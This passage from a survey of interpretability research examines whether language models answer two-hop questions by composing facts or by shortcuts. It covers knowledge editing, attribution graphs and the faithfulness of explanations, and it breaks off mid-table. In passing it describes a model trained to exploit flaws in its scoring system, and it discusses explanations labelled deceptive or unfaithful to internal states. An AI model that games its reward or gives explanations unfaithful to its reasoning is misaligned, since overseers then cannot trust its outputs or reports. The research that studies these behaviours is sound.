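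The link with frequency supports the shortcut explanation, but with every model and method, frequent pairs also produced more new answers than the full set. As with SOCRATES, the fame of the entities may explain part of the difference. Some old answers are also easy to guess: a model asked about the citizenship of Twitter's CEO might answer "United States" after an edit because that is a common answer.

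### Erasing the shortcut neurons

To look for the shortcuts inside the models, Ju and colleagues estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the answer. They raised the neuron's activity from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and measured how sensitive the answer's probability was at each step:

contribution = w × average of ∂P/∂w at w/20, 2w/20, …, w

Here w is the neuron's normal activity, P is the probability of the correct answer, and ∂P/∂w is the rate at which P changes with w. Neurons with a contribution above 0.2 counted as important. If a model composes, the neurons important for the full question should overlap with those important for its single hops.

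In GPT-J, the overlap was 2.9% for frequent pairs and 3.4% for the rest. With written reasoning, it rose to 3.5% and 3.6%. These differences were in the direction the researchers predicted, but small. The overlap was low in every condition, partly because the single-hop questions together activated about ten times as many neurons as the full question.

The researchers then set the important neurons for the frequent pairs' full questions to zero, on the theory that these neurons held the shortcut. This reduced the share of old answers by 7 to 10 percentage points in Llama 2 and by 0.5 to 4 points in GPT-J.

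New answers did not increase by as much as old answers fell. With MEND in Llama 2, old answers fell by almost 10 points, while new answers also fell, by about one. The largest increase in new answers, with MEMIT in Llama 2, was less than 3 points. If the shortcut alone had kept the models from composing, removing it should have produced many more new answers.

The method also can't distinguish shortcut neurons from neurons that support the old answer in some other way. It selects neurons by their contribution to the answer, so it would also pick out a neuron that helps produce "Asia" at the end of the compositional route. Erasing that neuron would make "Asia" less likely too. In their survey, Pan and colleagues say that failed edits are often due to "shortcut neurons" that link the first and last entities directly, but this experiment doesn't establish that the erased neurons do this.

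### Whether an unchanged answer means a shortcut

An edit can also fail to change the answer because the new fact never reaches the second hop. Yao and colleagues argue that this is common with methods that edit only one or a few layers. Editing an early layer may change the fact where the model looks it up for a first hop, but not in the later layers where it would look it up for a second hop.

In Llama 3 8B, ROME, which edits an early layer, scored 17% when the edited fact was the first hop and 8% when it was the second. WISE, which edits a late layer, scored 50% on the first hop and 67% on the second. In Qwen 2.5 7B, ROME scored 11% on the first hop and 8% on the second, and WISE scored 8% and 34%. These results suggest that surviving shortcuts aren't the only problem, because the layer of the edit shouldn't matter this much if they were.

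Layer-by-layer measurements in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) point the same way. The researchers traced 100 two-hop questions from a version of MQuAKE through GPT-2 Large. MLPs were important in layers 0 to 10, where standard editing methods usually make their changes, and also in layers 17 to 22. Both MLPs and attention components were important in layers 29 to 35. The researchers suggest that the middle layers might handle the second hop.

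Even without any edit, the bridge entity may not reach the last token, where it is needed for the answer. Yao and colleagues examined questions for which Llama 3 8B could recall both single facts. They could read the bridge entity at the last token in 68% of the questions the model answered correctly. Among the questions it got wrong, they could read it in 60% of cases where the model successfully used the same bridge entity and second relation in another question, and in 18% of cases where it did not do so in any question they tried.

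Different interventions helped with the two kinds of failure. Back-patching worked better on questions where the model could use the same bridge entity elsewhere, which suggests that the signal was present but weak. On the other questions, copying the bridge entity's state from the end of the first-hop phrase to the end of the question usually worked better, so the model had apparently not passed the information along. Either failure could also leave the old answer in place after a fact is edited.

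Yao and colleagues' own editing method, CaKE, trains the model on short problems that require the new fact. For a fact about Japan, the model may read that Japan is green and then have to find the capital of "the country colored in green". On MQuAKE's edited questions, Llama 3 8B reached 57% accuracy with CaKE, compared with 18% for ROME and 12% for MEMIT. CaKE doesn't look for or erase shortcut neurons, so many of the failures with other methods probably had another cause. But the extra training might have weakened some direct associations, so the comparison doesn't rule out shortcuts as a cause.

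Yao and colleagues also tested the shortcut explanation. They selected questions that Llama 3 8B could answer without the first relation. For example, it could name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is even when the question left out the words about the tower's location. Many researchers would discard such questions as shortcuts. Yao and colleagues edited the first-hop fact with the AlphaEdit method and asked the full question again. If the model had relied only on a direct association, it should have kept its old answer. In about 65% of cases, it gave the answer that followed from the edited fact.

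So the partial-question test seems to flag many questions that a model can answer by composition. The missing relation is often easy to infer, since a model that reads "Eiffel Tower" and "capital" may work out that the question is about France. But an edit could also change the model's whole representation of the Eiffel Tower, and with it the direct association with Paris. The 65% also does not apply to edits in general. On MQuAKE, which has longer chains and often needs several edits, AlphaEdit reached only 10%.

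### An attempt to sort questions by route

The Eiffel Tower result is a problem for studies that sort questions by route before looking inside the model. In *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) put a question in their shortcut set if the model could still answer it with the head entity or one of the relations missing. They put a question in the latent-reasoning set only if the model could not answer it with any one of those parts missing, the question had a single answer, and the model knew both facts and named the right bridge entity in its written reasoning.

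This produced 1,878 shortcut questions and 328 latent-reasoning questions from 4,728 two-hop questions for Llama 2 7B. More than half belonged to neither set. Meeting the requirement about written reasoning shows that the model can state the bridge entity, but doesn't show that it uses that entity when it answers immediately.

They then blocked attention from the last token to the head entity over several layers at a time. This reduced the answer's probability by at most 40% to 50% in both sets, so the intervention did not distinguish the two routes, which both need information about the head entity. The largest effect came slightly earlier for the shortcut questions, which would be consistent with their involving one fewer lookup.

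Reading the model's internal states with the logit lens separated the two sets of questions better. At the head entity's last token, the researchers took the 1,000 words the lens ranked most likely and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia passages about the bridge entity. That share rose in the middle layers for latent-reasoning questions but not for shortcut questions. The researchers also lowered the scores of words related to the bridge entity and converted the result back into an internal state. They report that information about the bridge entity was decisive for the second hop.

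A measure based on these word counts assigned about 90% of questions to the right set. For Llama 2 7B, 85% of the sorted questions were in the shortcut set, so if the test kept those proportions, calling every question a shortcut would have been almost as accurate. The "right" set was also just the one the researchers' filter had chosen. If many questions in the shortcut set resemble those whose answers changed after an edit, a measure can match the filter's labels without identifying the route the model took.

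### What each outcome can mean

Any of the three possible outcomes of an intervention can have several causes:

| The answer | Simplest explanation | Other explanations | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the new bridge entity | The model uses the bridge entity | The inserted state contained the new answer; the edit also changed the direct association; a strong change forced the model onto a route it would not normally rely on | Take the state from a question with a different second hop; try a weaker change |
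| Stays the same | A shortcut survives | Other components hold the bridge entity or compensate for its loss; the change was too weak, too late or in the wrong layers; both bridge entities lead to the same answer | Look for the new bridge entity in later layers; measure the answer's probability |
| Becomes something else | The change disrupted composition without completing it | The state was unlike any the model normally enters; the change damaged the head entity or the relation; the model doesn't know the second fact about the new bridge entity | Make a random change of the same size; see what kind of answer replaces the old one |

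An answer that changes to match the new bridge entity is the strongest evidence of composition, especially if it differs from the answer to the question the inserted state came from. For example, if a "China" state recorded during a question about a capital is inserted into a question about a currency, it could lead to "renminbi" only through a new second lookup. The test that moved antonyms from a German task to a Spanish one used the same approach. Such a result shows that the model can use the bridge entity in that form, but not how much the unmodified answer depended on it, because an unusually strong "China" state could override a shortcut that would otherwise have decided the answer.

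An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Suppose Austin's raw score is 3 points above the next answer's, and features for Texas supply 2 of those points. Removing them leaves Austin ahead by 1 point, so the answer stays the same even though the model was using Texas. Measuring probabilities is therefore better than looking only at the top answer. The "state" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B might have contributed to "Austin" even though changing them never displaced it.

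Even measuring the answer's probability can miss a component's contribution, because other components may compensate when that component is changed. When Yang, Sun and colleagues blocked attention to the words for the relations, the answer's probability barely fell and sometimes rose. They think redundant attention components probably explain this. The small effect can't mean that the model doesn't use those words, because they determine whether a question asks for a capital or a language. Researchers can test for compensation by changing several components together and checking whether the combined effect is larger than the separate effects suggest.

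If the answer becomes something else, the kind of error can indicate what went wrong. "Oklahoma City" in place of "Austin" suggests that the model still looked for a state capital but no longer had the right state. "Texas" suggests that the second hop failed. An unrelated word might mean only that the intervention broke something. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that setting neurons to zero can put a model in a state that no ordinary text would produce, so for most of their evaluations they set neurons to their average value instead. Averages are also safer than large negative multipliers, which push a neuron past zero in the opposite direction.

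Edits leave even more room for other answers. Ju and colleagues confirmed that their models knew each individual fact after an edit, so missing knowledge can't explain the many answers that were neither old nor new. The edit may have disturbed other facts, or the models may have failed to combine the facts, as they often do with unedited ones.

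## Measuring two routes that run on the same question

Most interventions on the bridge entity test whether the model used it. When both routes run, researchers also need to measure how much each contributed, because the model may have used Texas while a direct link from Dallas also contributed to the answer.

The statement that a model "uses both routes" can mean three different things:

- The model uses different routes for different kinds of question. It might compose when it translates an antonym but take a shortcut when it gives a film director's birth year.
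- The model uses different routes for different items of the same kind. It might go through Vermont for Burlington but straight from Dallas to Austin.
- Both routes contribute to the same answer.

Averages can reveal a difference between kinds of question. Khandelwal and Pavlick's two-peaked distribution is evidence of such a difference, since the intermediate answer was usually either clearly readable or almost absent. To show that questions of the same kind differ, researchers have to measure each question separately. To show that both routes contribute to one answer, they have to change both routes while the model processes the same question.

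An average can't show whether a model combines both routes on each question or uses different routes on different questions. Suppose that removing the bridge entity lowers the support for the right answer by 60% on average over 100 questions. The bridge entity might provide 60% of the support on every question, or all of it on 60 questions and none on the other 40.

### How an attribution graph represents the Dallas question

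Lindsey and colleagues claim that both routes contribute to the Dallas answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their main tool is the attribution graph, which Patel and colleagues later made for Gemma 2 2B. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build these graphs.

They first train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a "replacement model" that is easier to interpret than the original but less accurate. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, although these prompts excluded the easiest predictions.

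To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and they fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. With these changes, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The researchers can then calculate how strongly each active feature affects another:

influence of feature s on feature t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

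The influences arriving at a feature add up to its total input. A complete graph can have millions of these connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes nine tenths of the features and other nodes, and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

For the Dallas question, the graph contains these paths:

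- "Dallas" features, with some help from "state" features, activate a group of "Texas" features.
- "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals in general.
- The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together make Austin more likely, partly by acting on the output directly and partly by activating "say Austin" features.
- "Dallas" features also activate "say Austin" features directly, without going through Texas.

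Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude 3.5 Haiku carries out both steps here, and that this two-step reasoning "coexists alongside 'shortcut' reasoning". They compare this to a "coherent feedforward loop", a common pattern in biology where one component influences another both directly and through an intermediary, with the same effect. Their wording implies that both routes favour Austin, but not how much each contributes, and they give no figure for this.

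The group labels are also approximate. One of the "Texas" features mainly responds to text about the state's law and government, and one of the "say Austin" features responds to landmarks in central Texas. A direct connection from "Dallas" to a landmark feature like this may partly reflect geography rather than a memorised link between Dallas and the name of the capital.

### Replacing Texas with other places

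An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They suppressed groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" features and made the model answer with other state capitals, such as Albany and Sacramento. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the "say a capital" features but left the "Texas" features largely unchanged. The model therefore seems to process the two parts of the question along separate paths before combining them.

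They then replaced the model's representation of Texas with that of other places. To do this, they gave the model similar prompts about other cities and identified the features that represented the state, province, country or empire. They activated those features during the Dallas question while setting the "Texas" features to −2 times their normal activity. Without this intervention, the model gave Austin a probability of 98%.

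| Replacement for Texas | City in the source prompt | Strength of the new features | New top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The prompt still mentioned Dallas and asked about a state, yet the model named the capital of the Byzantine Empire. This is strong evidence that the later layers can look up the capital of whatever place the earlier layers supply. The replacements that were not US states needed four times the strength, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features may fit less naturally into the computation for this prompt.

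Every source prompt also asked for a capital, so the "California" features might have carried some information about Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues reduced this risk by putting "say Sacramento" features in a separate group and choosing all their groups before measuring the effects. But using features from a question with a different second hop would have been a stricter test.

The swaps also provide little evidence of how strong the shortcut is. Setting the "Texas" features to −2 times their normal activity makes them suppress Austin instead of just removing their support for it, perhaps by enough to cancel any support that comes directly from "Dallas". Suppressing the "Dallas" features doesn't isolate the shortcut either, because both routes begin there. No intervention removed only the direct connection, so the evidence for the shortcut comes only from the graph, whereas the original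 model also provides evidence for the route through Texas.

This matters because Lindsey and colleagues report several limits to their graphs. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes that capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They present these examples as proof that a mechanism can exist, but can't guarantee that it operates elsewhere. The graphs also don't show why attention moves information from one position to another. For instance, a graph can show information about Dallas arriving at the end of the sentence without showing why the model moved it there.

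The correction terms guarantee that the replacement reproduces the original output, but as Ameisen and colleagues point out, the two models could still compute that output in different ways. Some tests on internal features can't detect such a difference, because the method holds activity before a chosen layer at values that agree with the graph's direct effects. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's actual answers as the most important check. The Texas swaps pass that check, but nobody has applied it to the direct connection from Dallas.

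### Why removing one route at a time can mislead

To see what measuring both routes would take, suppose the compositional route adds 3 units of support for Austin and the shortcut route adds 2. The model answers "Austin" if the total support is at least 1.5 units, and otherwise gives another answer.

With both routes intact, Austin has 5 units of support. Removing the compositional route leaves 2 and removing the shortcut leaves 3, and either amount is enough to produce the answer. Support falls to zero and the answer changes only when both routes are removed. The two routes therefore supply all the support, and each can produce the answer alone. A researcher who removed one route at a time would find that neither was necessary, and might wrongly conclude that the model uses neither or that it uses some undiscovered third route.

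Now suppose a rival answer is stronger, so Austin needs 4 units. The routes contribute the same amounts as before, but removing either one now changes the answer, so the same researcher would find that both are necessary. If Austin needed 2.5 units, removing the compositional route would change the answer but removing the shortcut would not, so only composition would seem to matter. Whether a route is necessary depends on how strong the rival answer is as well as on how much the route contributes.

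A model may also compensate for damage. Suppose that whenever one route is missing, the other adds 2 extra units. Removing the compositional route then leaves 2 + 2 = 4 units, and removing the shortcut leaves 3 + 2 = 5. Even with a threshold of 4, the answer survives either change:

| Routes left | Support | Answer if 1.5 needed | Answer if 4 needed | Support with compensation | Answer if 4 needed, with compensation |
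|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | Austin | Austin | 5 | Austin |
| Shortcut only | 2 | Austin | Another | 4 | Austin |
| Compositional only | 3 | Austin | Another | 5 | Austin |
| Neither | 0 | Another | Another | 0 | Another |

Measuring the support itself solves the threshold problem but not the compensation problem. Without compensation, removing composition lowers the support by 3 units and removing the shortcut lowers it by 2, which are their true contributions. With compensation, these losses shrink to 1 and 0, so the shortcut appears to contribute nothing.

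Researchers can detect this by also removing both routes together. If the routes simply add up, the two separate losses should equal the joint loss:

loss without both = loss without the compositional route + loss without the shortcut

In the simple model, the joint loss of 5 equals the sum of the separate losses, 3 and 2. In the compensating model, the joint loss is also 5, but the separate losses add up to only 1. This gap could arise because one route became stronger after the other was removed, or because both routes always ran at full strength and extra support beyond a certain level had no effect. Researchers would need to measure the remaining route directly to tell which.

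The unit of measurement matters too. Suppose there is one rival answer with a fixed raw score of 1.5, and the model converts scores into probabilities with a softmax. Austin has a probability of 97% with both routes, 62% without the compositional route, 82% without the shortcut, and 18% without either. Removing each route alone lowers the probability by 35 and 15 percentage points respectively, but removing both lowers it by 79. The probabilities make it look as if the routes compensate for each other, although their contributions to the raw score simply add. This happens because probabilities flatten out near 100%, so removing the first route lowers the probability less than removing the second. Using raw scores, or the difference between the scores of two answers, avoids this problem.

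Suppressing even a weak route can change an answer. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, one of which was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model said "Chocolate". Most of the support for this answer came from general recipe features, and only a little came through features that represent the scoring flaws. Suppressing the scoring-flaw features still changed the answer to "vegetables". As with Texas, Lindsey and colleagues pushed these features below zero, so their normal contribution may not have been decisive.

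### Routes that add up in the recall of a single fact

The connections in an attribution graph can't show whether two routes add up in the original model, because the method makes the inputs to each feature add up by design. Better evidence comes from a related problem, the recall of single facts that change over time. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) gave models prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid, or Juventus if the year is changed to 2020.

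These questions have one hop, and both routes that Niwa and colleagues found carry information about the year. Neither is a shortcut in the sense used for two-hop questions. On the subject-mediated route, this information reaches the words "Cristiano Ronaldo", so the model's representation of him already favours his club at that time. On the direct route, it goes straight to the last word of the prompt, and MLPs in the upper layers turn it into a preference for one club.

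Niwa and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used only facts that a model got right for at least two years with different answers. They controlled which words could receive information from the year, and compared four conditions: both routes available, only the subject-mediated route, only the direct route, and neither. In each condition, they measured how far the right answer's score exceeded that of an answer that is right for another year. The gain from a route is the increase in this margin over the condition with neither route.

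In three of the models, the sum of the two separate gains was within 5% of the gain with both routes. In the fourth, a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, the sum was 7% below the combined gain. The gains also roughly added up for individual questions, with a typical discrepancy of 0.05 to 0.07 against a typical combined gain of 0.34 to 0.81, although the discrepancy was 0.25 or more in 9% to 19% of questions. The two routes together supplied 69% to 90% of the year's total effect, and the rest depended on information from the year reaching other words in the prompt.

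The study has evidence on each of the three meanings of "both routes", though for single facts:

- The balance differed between kinds of question. The subject-mediated route supplied 64% to 75% of the combined gain for questions about the position somebody held, but only 20% to 46% for questions about sports teams.
- The balance also differed between individual subjects and relations, and the models tended to agree about which ones relied more on which route. This suggests that the balance depends on the fact as well as on the model.
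- Among questions where at least one route helped, both routes helped in 73% to 82%. When Niwa and colleagues required each route to have more than a trivial effect, the figure fell to between 42% and 66%, depending on the model and the cut-off.

Niwa and colleagues also tested whether each route compensates for weakness in the other. Across questions, a larger contribution from one route went with a smaller contribution from the other. This pattern would appear even without compensation, because the researchers expressed both contributions as shares of the same total. To test for compensation, they had to weaken one route and measure the other.

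They removed information about the year from the words for the subject and then gave the direct route the signal for a different year. The measured effect of the direct route rose by between 0.17 and 0.30, where 1 is the full difference between the two years. But it rose by the same amount when they weakened the subject-mediated route without sending a new signal through the direct one, so the increase came from the change to the subject's words. After they subtracted this increase, the remaining change was between −0.045 and 0.010. They could not distinguish it from zero in any of the four models, so weakening one route had not measurably strengthened the other.

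This is good evidence that two routes can work in parallel without compensating for each other, but it may not apply to two-hop questions. All the prompts were in English, came from one dataset and put the year before the subject. The subject-mediated route needs that order, because the model can't use later words when it processes the subject. Niwa and colleagues didn't test larger models or other kinds of condition, such as a location.

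Their design would also be hard to copy for the Dallas question. The researchers could block either route because the year has its own place in the prompt and the two routes read it from different places. In the Dallas question, both routes start from the word "Dallas", and the model may form its representation of Texas there. If it does, stopping the last word from reading "Dallas" would weaken both routes. Researchers would need a finer intervention, such as removing what the "Dallas" features add to the "say Austin" features without changing their effect on the "Texas" features. They could then remove the effect of the "Texas" features separately, remove both effects together, and check whether the combined loss equals the sum of the separate losses.

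### Several paths to one fact

Another study of single facts shows why researchers can't assume that compensation is absent. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers a model needs to retrieve a fact about an entity. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

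They first found the earliest layer after which the model could answer "German" without further processing at the words "Angela Merkel". They then searched for a smaller set of layers that was enough to produce the same answer. In the layers they wanted to leave out, they replaced the model's internal states for Merkel with its states for someone with a different mother tongue, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", those layers were unnecessary. The search skipped as many layers as possible at each step, until it reached a path in which every remaining layer was necessary.

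Processing at the entity's name usually finished early, around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. The paths averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial embedding. When the researchers extended the search into later layers, they found a different path that also produced the right answer for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended much deeper, around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of prompts, joining the beginning of one path to the end of the other also produced the right answer.

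This redundancy is between different sets of layers that retrieve the same fact, so it is not evidence that a compositional route and a shortcut run together. It shows only that the model can use another path when an experimenter blocks the usual one. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether an undisturbed model uses the deeper layers this way, or whether they are just leftovers from training. Their search could have missed other paths, so they regard their estimate of redundancy as a lower bound.

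If similar redundancy exists for two-hop questions, blocking a few layers may not remove the compositional route, because the model could retrieve Texas in other layers. Hochman and colleagues point to earlier research on this kind of compensation, sometimes called the hydra effect. Niwa and colleagues found no compensation between their two routes, but that doesn't rule out compensation within a route. An experiment on Dallas would have to confirm that the model could no longer retrieve Texas before attributing any remaining support for Austin to a shortcut.

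### Two relations merged into one

Besides composing two facts or recalling a particular link from Dallas to Austin, a model could use a more general shortcut that merges two relations into one. For example, a person's mother tongue is usually the main language of their home country. A model could find that Merkel is from Germany and then that Germans speak German. Or it could have learned a single step from people to their languages and use it even when a question spells out both relations. Hochman and colleagues treat Merkel's mother tongue as a single fact, but their method does not test whether the model goes through Germany.

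In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report some results that fit this possibility. They asked small language models, mainly versions of GPT-2, for the official currency and the capital of the home country of the French fashion designer Thierry Mugler. When they removed the words for the first hop, the model still gave the answer. They conclude that it relies on the subject and the relation whether or not the sentence is grammatical. If "Mugler" and "currency" are enough, the model may have learned to go from people to currencies in one step. But it could also have inferred that the question was about his country and looked up France internally, as Llama 3 8B apparently did for many of the landmark questions whose answers changed after an edit.

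The same study isolated circuits, the parts of a model that matter most for a particular kind of fact. In GPT-2 Medium, the circuit for a country's language had 329 connections, while the circuit for a person's native language had 92. If the model found a person's language by first identifying their country and then that country's language, we might expect the second circuit to be at least as large as the first. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers built each circuit by discarding connections with small effects, and circuit sizes varied widely for other kinds of fact too. The smaller circuit also ranked the right language among its top ten predictions for only 76% of the facts used to build it, whereas the full model had passed this test on all of them.

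Unlike a memorised pair, a merged relation could work for people whom the model has never seen mentioned with their language, as long as the model has some information about where they come from. It would also depend on what the question asks for. An association between Dallas and Austin might make Austin more likely in any question about Dallas, including one about the largest city in its state. But a merged step from cities to state capitals should favour Austin only when the question asks for a capital. Lindsey and colleagues' graph for one prompt isn't enough to distinguish these explanations of the direct connection.

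Exceptions would help to identify a merged relation. For example, the architect Antoni Gaudí came from Spain, but his mother tongue was Catalan. A model that composes should answer "Spanish" when asked for the official language of his home country. If it answers "Catalan", it may have treated the question as one about his mother tongue, or it may simply associate Gaudí with Catalonia. Replacing Spain with another country inside the model, and then asking about people with less famous regional ties, would help to distinguish these explanations.

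## Comparing a stated chain with the model's internal states

If a model answers "Austin" and then explains that Dallas is in Texas, researchers can test whether the explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model's internal states from the forward pass that produced "Austin". They need other tests for a chain written before the answer.

### Searching for the entity that an explanation names

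Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, automate this comparison for explanations written after the answer. They first released the method in June 2025 and revised it in January 2026. The model answers a two-hop question and then receives the request "Give me a simple explanation of your answer." The procedure has three steps:

1. Another model, Qwen3-32B, extracts the bridge entity from the explanation. If the question asks for the home country of the director of *Persona*, it looks for the director that the explanation names, such as Ingmar Bergman.
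2. Patchscopes puts the model's internal states into words. It reads the last token of the head entity, here the film title, at seven layers in the first half of the network, and produces two descriptions per layer.
3. The explanation scores 1 if the entity it names appears in any of these descriptions, and 0 if it doesn't.

The extraction step seems reliable. Using Microsoft's Phi-4 for it instead of Qwen changed the results by only about one percentage point.

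Bhan and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B on the dataset that Biran and colleagues had built from Wikidata, sampling 1,500 correct and 1,500 incorrect answers. They also tested the largest Gemma on SOCRATES. These are the rates for correct answers:

| Model and dataset | Explanation names the right bridge entity | Readout finds the right bridge entity | Readout finds the entity that the explanation names |
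|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Wikidata | 58% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Wikidata | 74% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B, Wikidata | 78% | 65% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B, Wikidata | 70% | 53% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 27B, SOCRATES | 73% | 36% | 27% |

The last column, the faithfulness score, can exceed the column before it because it also counts matches on a wrong entity. For example, if the explanation names the wrong director and the readout gives the same director, the explanation scores 1.

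The explanations named the right bridge entity almost as often on SOCRATES as on the Wikidata questions, but the readout found it only about half as often. Most bridge entities in SOCRATES are years. A short description of a person is more likely to mention a profession than a birth year, so Patchscopes may miss years that the model has retrieved. The model may also have reached some of these answers without the year. It answered only 3.4% of the SOCRATES questions correctly, which would be about 250 answers if Bhan and colleagues used the whole set.

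### Kinds of match and mismatch

Bhan and colleagues sort the results into ten categories, five for correct answers and five for incorrect ones. The categories for correct answers are below, with the range of shares over the four models on the Wikidata questions:

| Label in the paper | Explanation | Internal states | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable oracle | Names the right bridge entity | Contain it | The answer is "USA", and both the explanation and the states point to Pierre Omidyar | 40–62% |
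| Explainer parrot | Names the right bridge entity | Readout doesn't find it | The answer is "Germany", and the explanation correctly names Wim Wenders | 15–20% |
| Shortcut learning | Names a wrong one | Readout finds neither | The answer is "France", and the explanation wrongly names Alain Resnais | 13–28% |
| Alternative reasoning pathway | Names a wrong one | Contain the wrong one | The answer is "Japan", and both wrongly point to Square Enix | 5–8% |
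| Deceptiveness or hallucination | Names a wrong one or none | Contain the right one | The question asks for the father of Carol Chomsky's spouse. The explanation calls her husband Morris Halle, but the states point to Noam Chomsky | 3–6% |

For the Gemma models, the most common category among incorrect answers was "second-hop reasoning failure", at 41% to 43%. In these cases the explanation named the right bridge entity and the readout detected it, but the model still gave the wrong answer.

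### What a mismatch shows

The readout did not find the right bridge entity for 35% to 52% of the correct answers on the Wikidata questions. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models may have used a direct association between the head and answer entities, or reached the answer some other way.

Every "explainer parrot" in Gemma 2 27B could be an accurate explanation that the readout failed to confirm. The model named the right bridge entity in about 78 of every 100 explanations. Patchscopes found that entity in 62 of the 78 cases and missed it in about 15. If the model had used the bridge entity in all 78 cases and Patchscopes had missed one in five, the expected result would be 62 matches and 16 misses, almost exactly the observed counts.

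A miss rate of one in five is plausible, since the method reads only one token position and seven layers. It would miss a bridge entity that formed later in the network or at another word. However, Bhan and colleagues varied the number of states they searched and found that the scores changed little.

The labels are also more specific than the evidence. If a model takes a shortcut and then correctly recalls Wim Wenders while explaining, the case counts as an "explainer parrot". "Shortcut learning" covers only cases where the explanation is wrong as well, so its share doesn't measure how often models take shortcuts. The sampling also didn't require that models could recall both single facts, and it didn't exclude questions whose answers they could guess. A model that can't recall a film's director may guess "France", then guess a French director when asked to explain.

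"Deceptiveness" is the hardest label to justify. In one of the paper's examples, the model answered "Germany" and gave an explanation that named no bridge entity, although *The Lost Honour of Katharina Blum* could be read from its internal states. The explanation omits the film but doesn't misstate anything about it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers often confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards another answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it, and examined the cases where the model adopted that answer. A single chain usually didn't mention the hint, but when they sampled 16 chains from Gemma 3 4B, at least one mentioned the professor in close to 90% of cases. The figure stayed below 50% for two Llama models, and extra samples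 hardly helped when the hint was hidden in metadata or formatting.

This is a reason to sample several explanations for each two-hop question before concluding that a model leaves out the bridge entity. More samples also give the model more chances to name it by luck, so the number of samples has to be the same in every comparison.

### What a match shows

The two-hop score detects whether the named entity is present in the internal states, but not whether the model used it. For example, in the large "second-hop reasoning failure" category, the right bridge entity was present but the answer was still wrong.

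An entity can also appear in a model's internal states for reasons unrelated to the question. When a model reads the title *Persona*, its internal states may represent Bergman even if the question is about the film's release year. In the Chomsky example, the readout came from the last token of "Carol Chomsky". Many models would probably associate that surname with Noam Chomsky whatever the question, and the surname also makes "William Chomsky" an easier guess for Noam's father.

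Yang and colleagues guarded against some clues of this kind when they built SOCRATES. For questions whose intermediate step is a university's country or a person's country of birth, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to guess the country from the name alone. They removed the question if either model guessed correctly, as with the University of Washington, whose name indicates the United States.

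Bhan and colleagues tested whether their score helps to diagnose errors. They supplied the correct first fact in the prompt for questions the Gemma models had got wrong. This should help most when the explanation had named the wrong bridge entity, and that difference should be larger for explanations that matched the internal states. They ran a similar test with the second fact, and another that changed the second relation in questions the model had answered correctly. Across the three tests and three model sizes, eight of nine results were in the expected direction, though some were close to zero. The score seems to contain some useful information, but the tests changed the prompt and not the internal states, so they don't show what the original answer depended on.

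The same framework includes a stronger test, which Bhan and colleagues applied only to text classification. They removed the internal direction for a concept that the explanation mentioned, such as "financial markets", and measured whether the probability of the model's answer fell. The equivalent test for a two-hop question would be to replace Texas with California at the position where the readout found Texas, as Zahedi and colleagues did in Gemma 3 4B, and check whether the answer changed to Sacramento.

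They also trained a linear probe to recognise explanations with a score of 0 and pushed the model's states in the opposite direction. On two-hop questions, 9% to 11% of the steered explanations matched the internal states. Because the probe was trained on the scores, it may also have learned their mistakes, and a steered explanation may differ from the one the model would have given without steering.

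### Asking the sub-questions separately

An easier check is to ask the model each single-hop question and compare the results with its two-hop answer. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, January 2026) did this. The prompt supplied the facts in two documents, sometimes in different languages, so the results concern reading rather than recall from training. For example, an English document might state that Shirley Temple played Corliss Archer in a film, and a French one might give the government post she later held.

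They removed questions that the tested models could answer without both documents, then asked Gemma 3 27B each sub-question. The table shows how often the model got the first sub-question wrong but the second right, as a share of correct two-hop answers:

| Language of the question | All text in that language | Documents in other languages |
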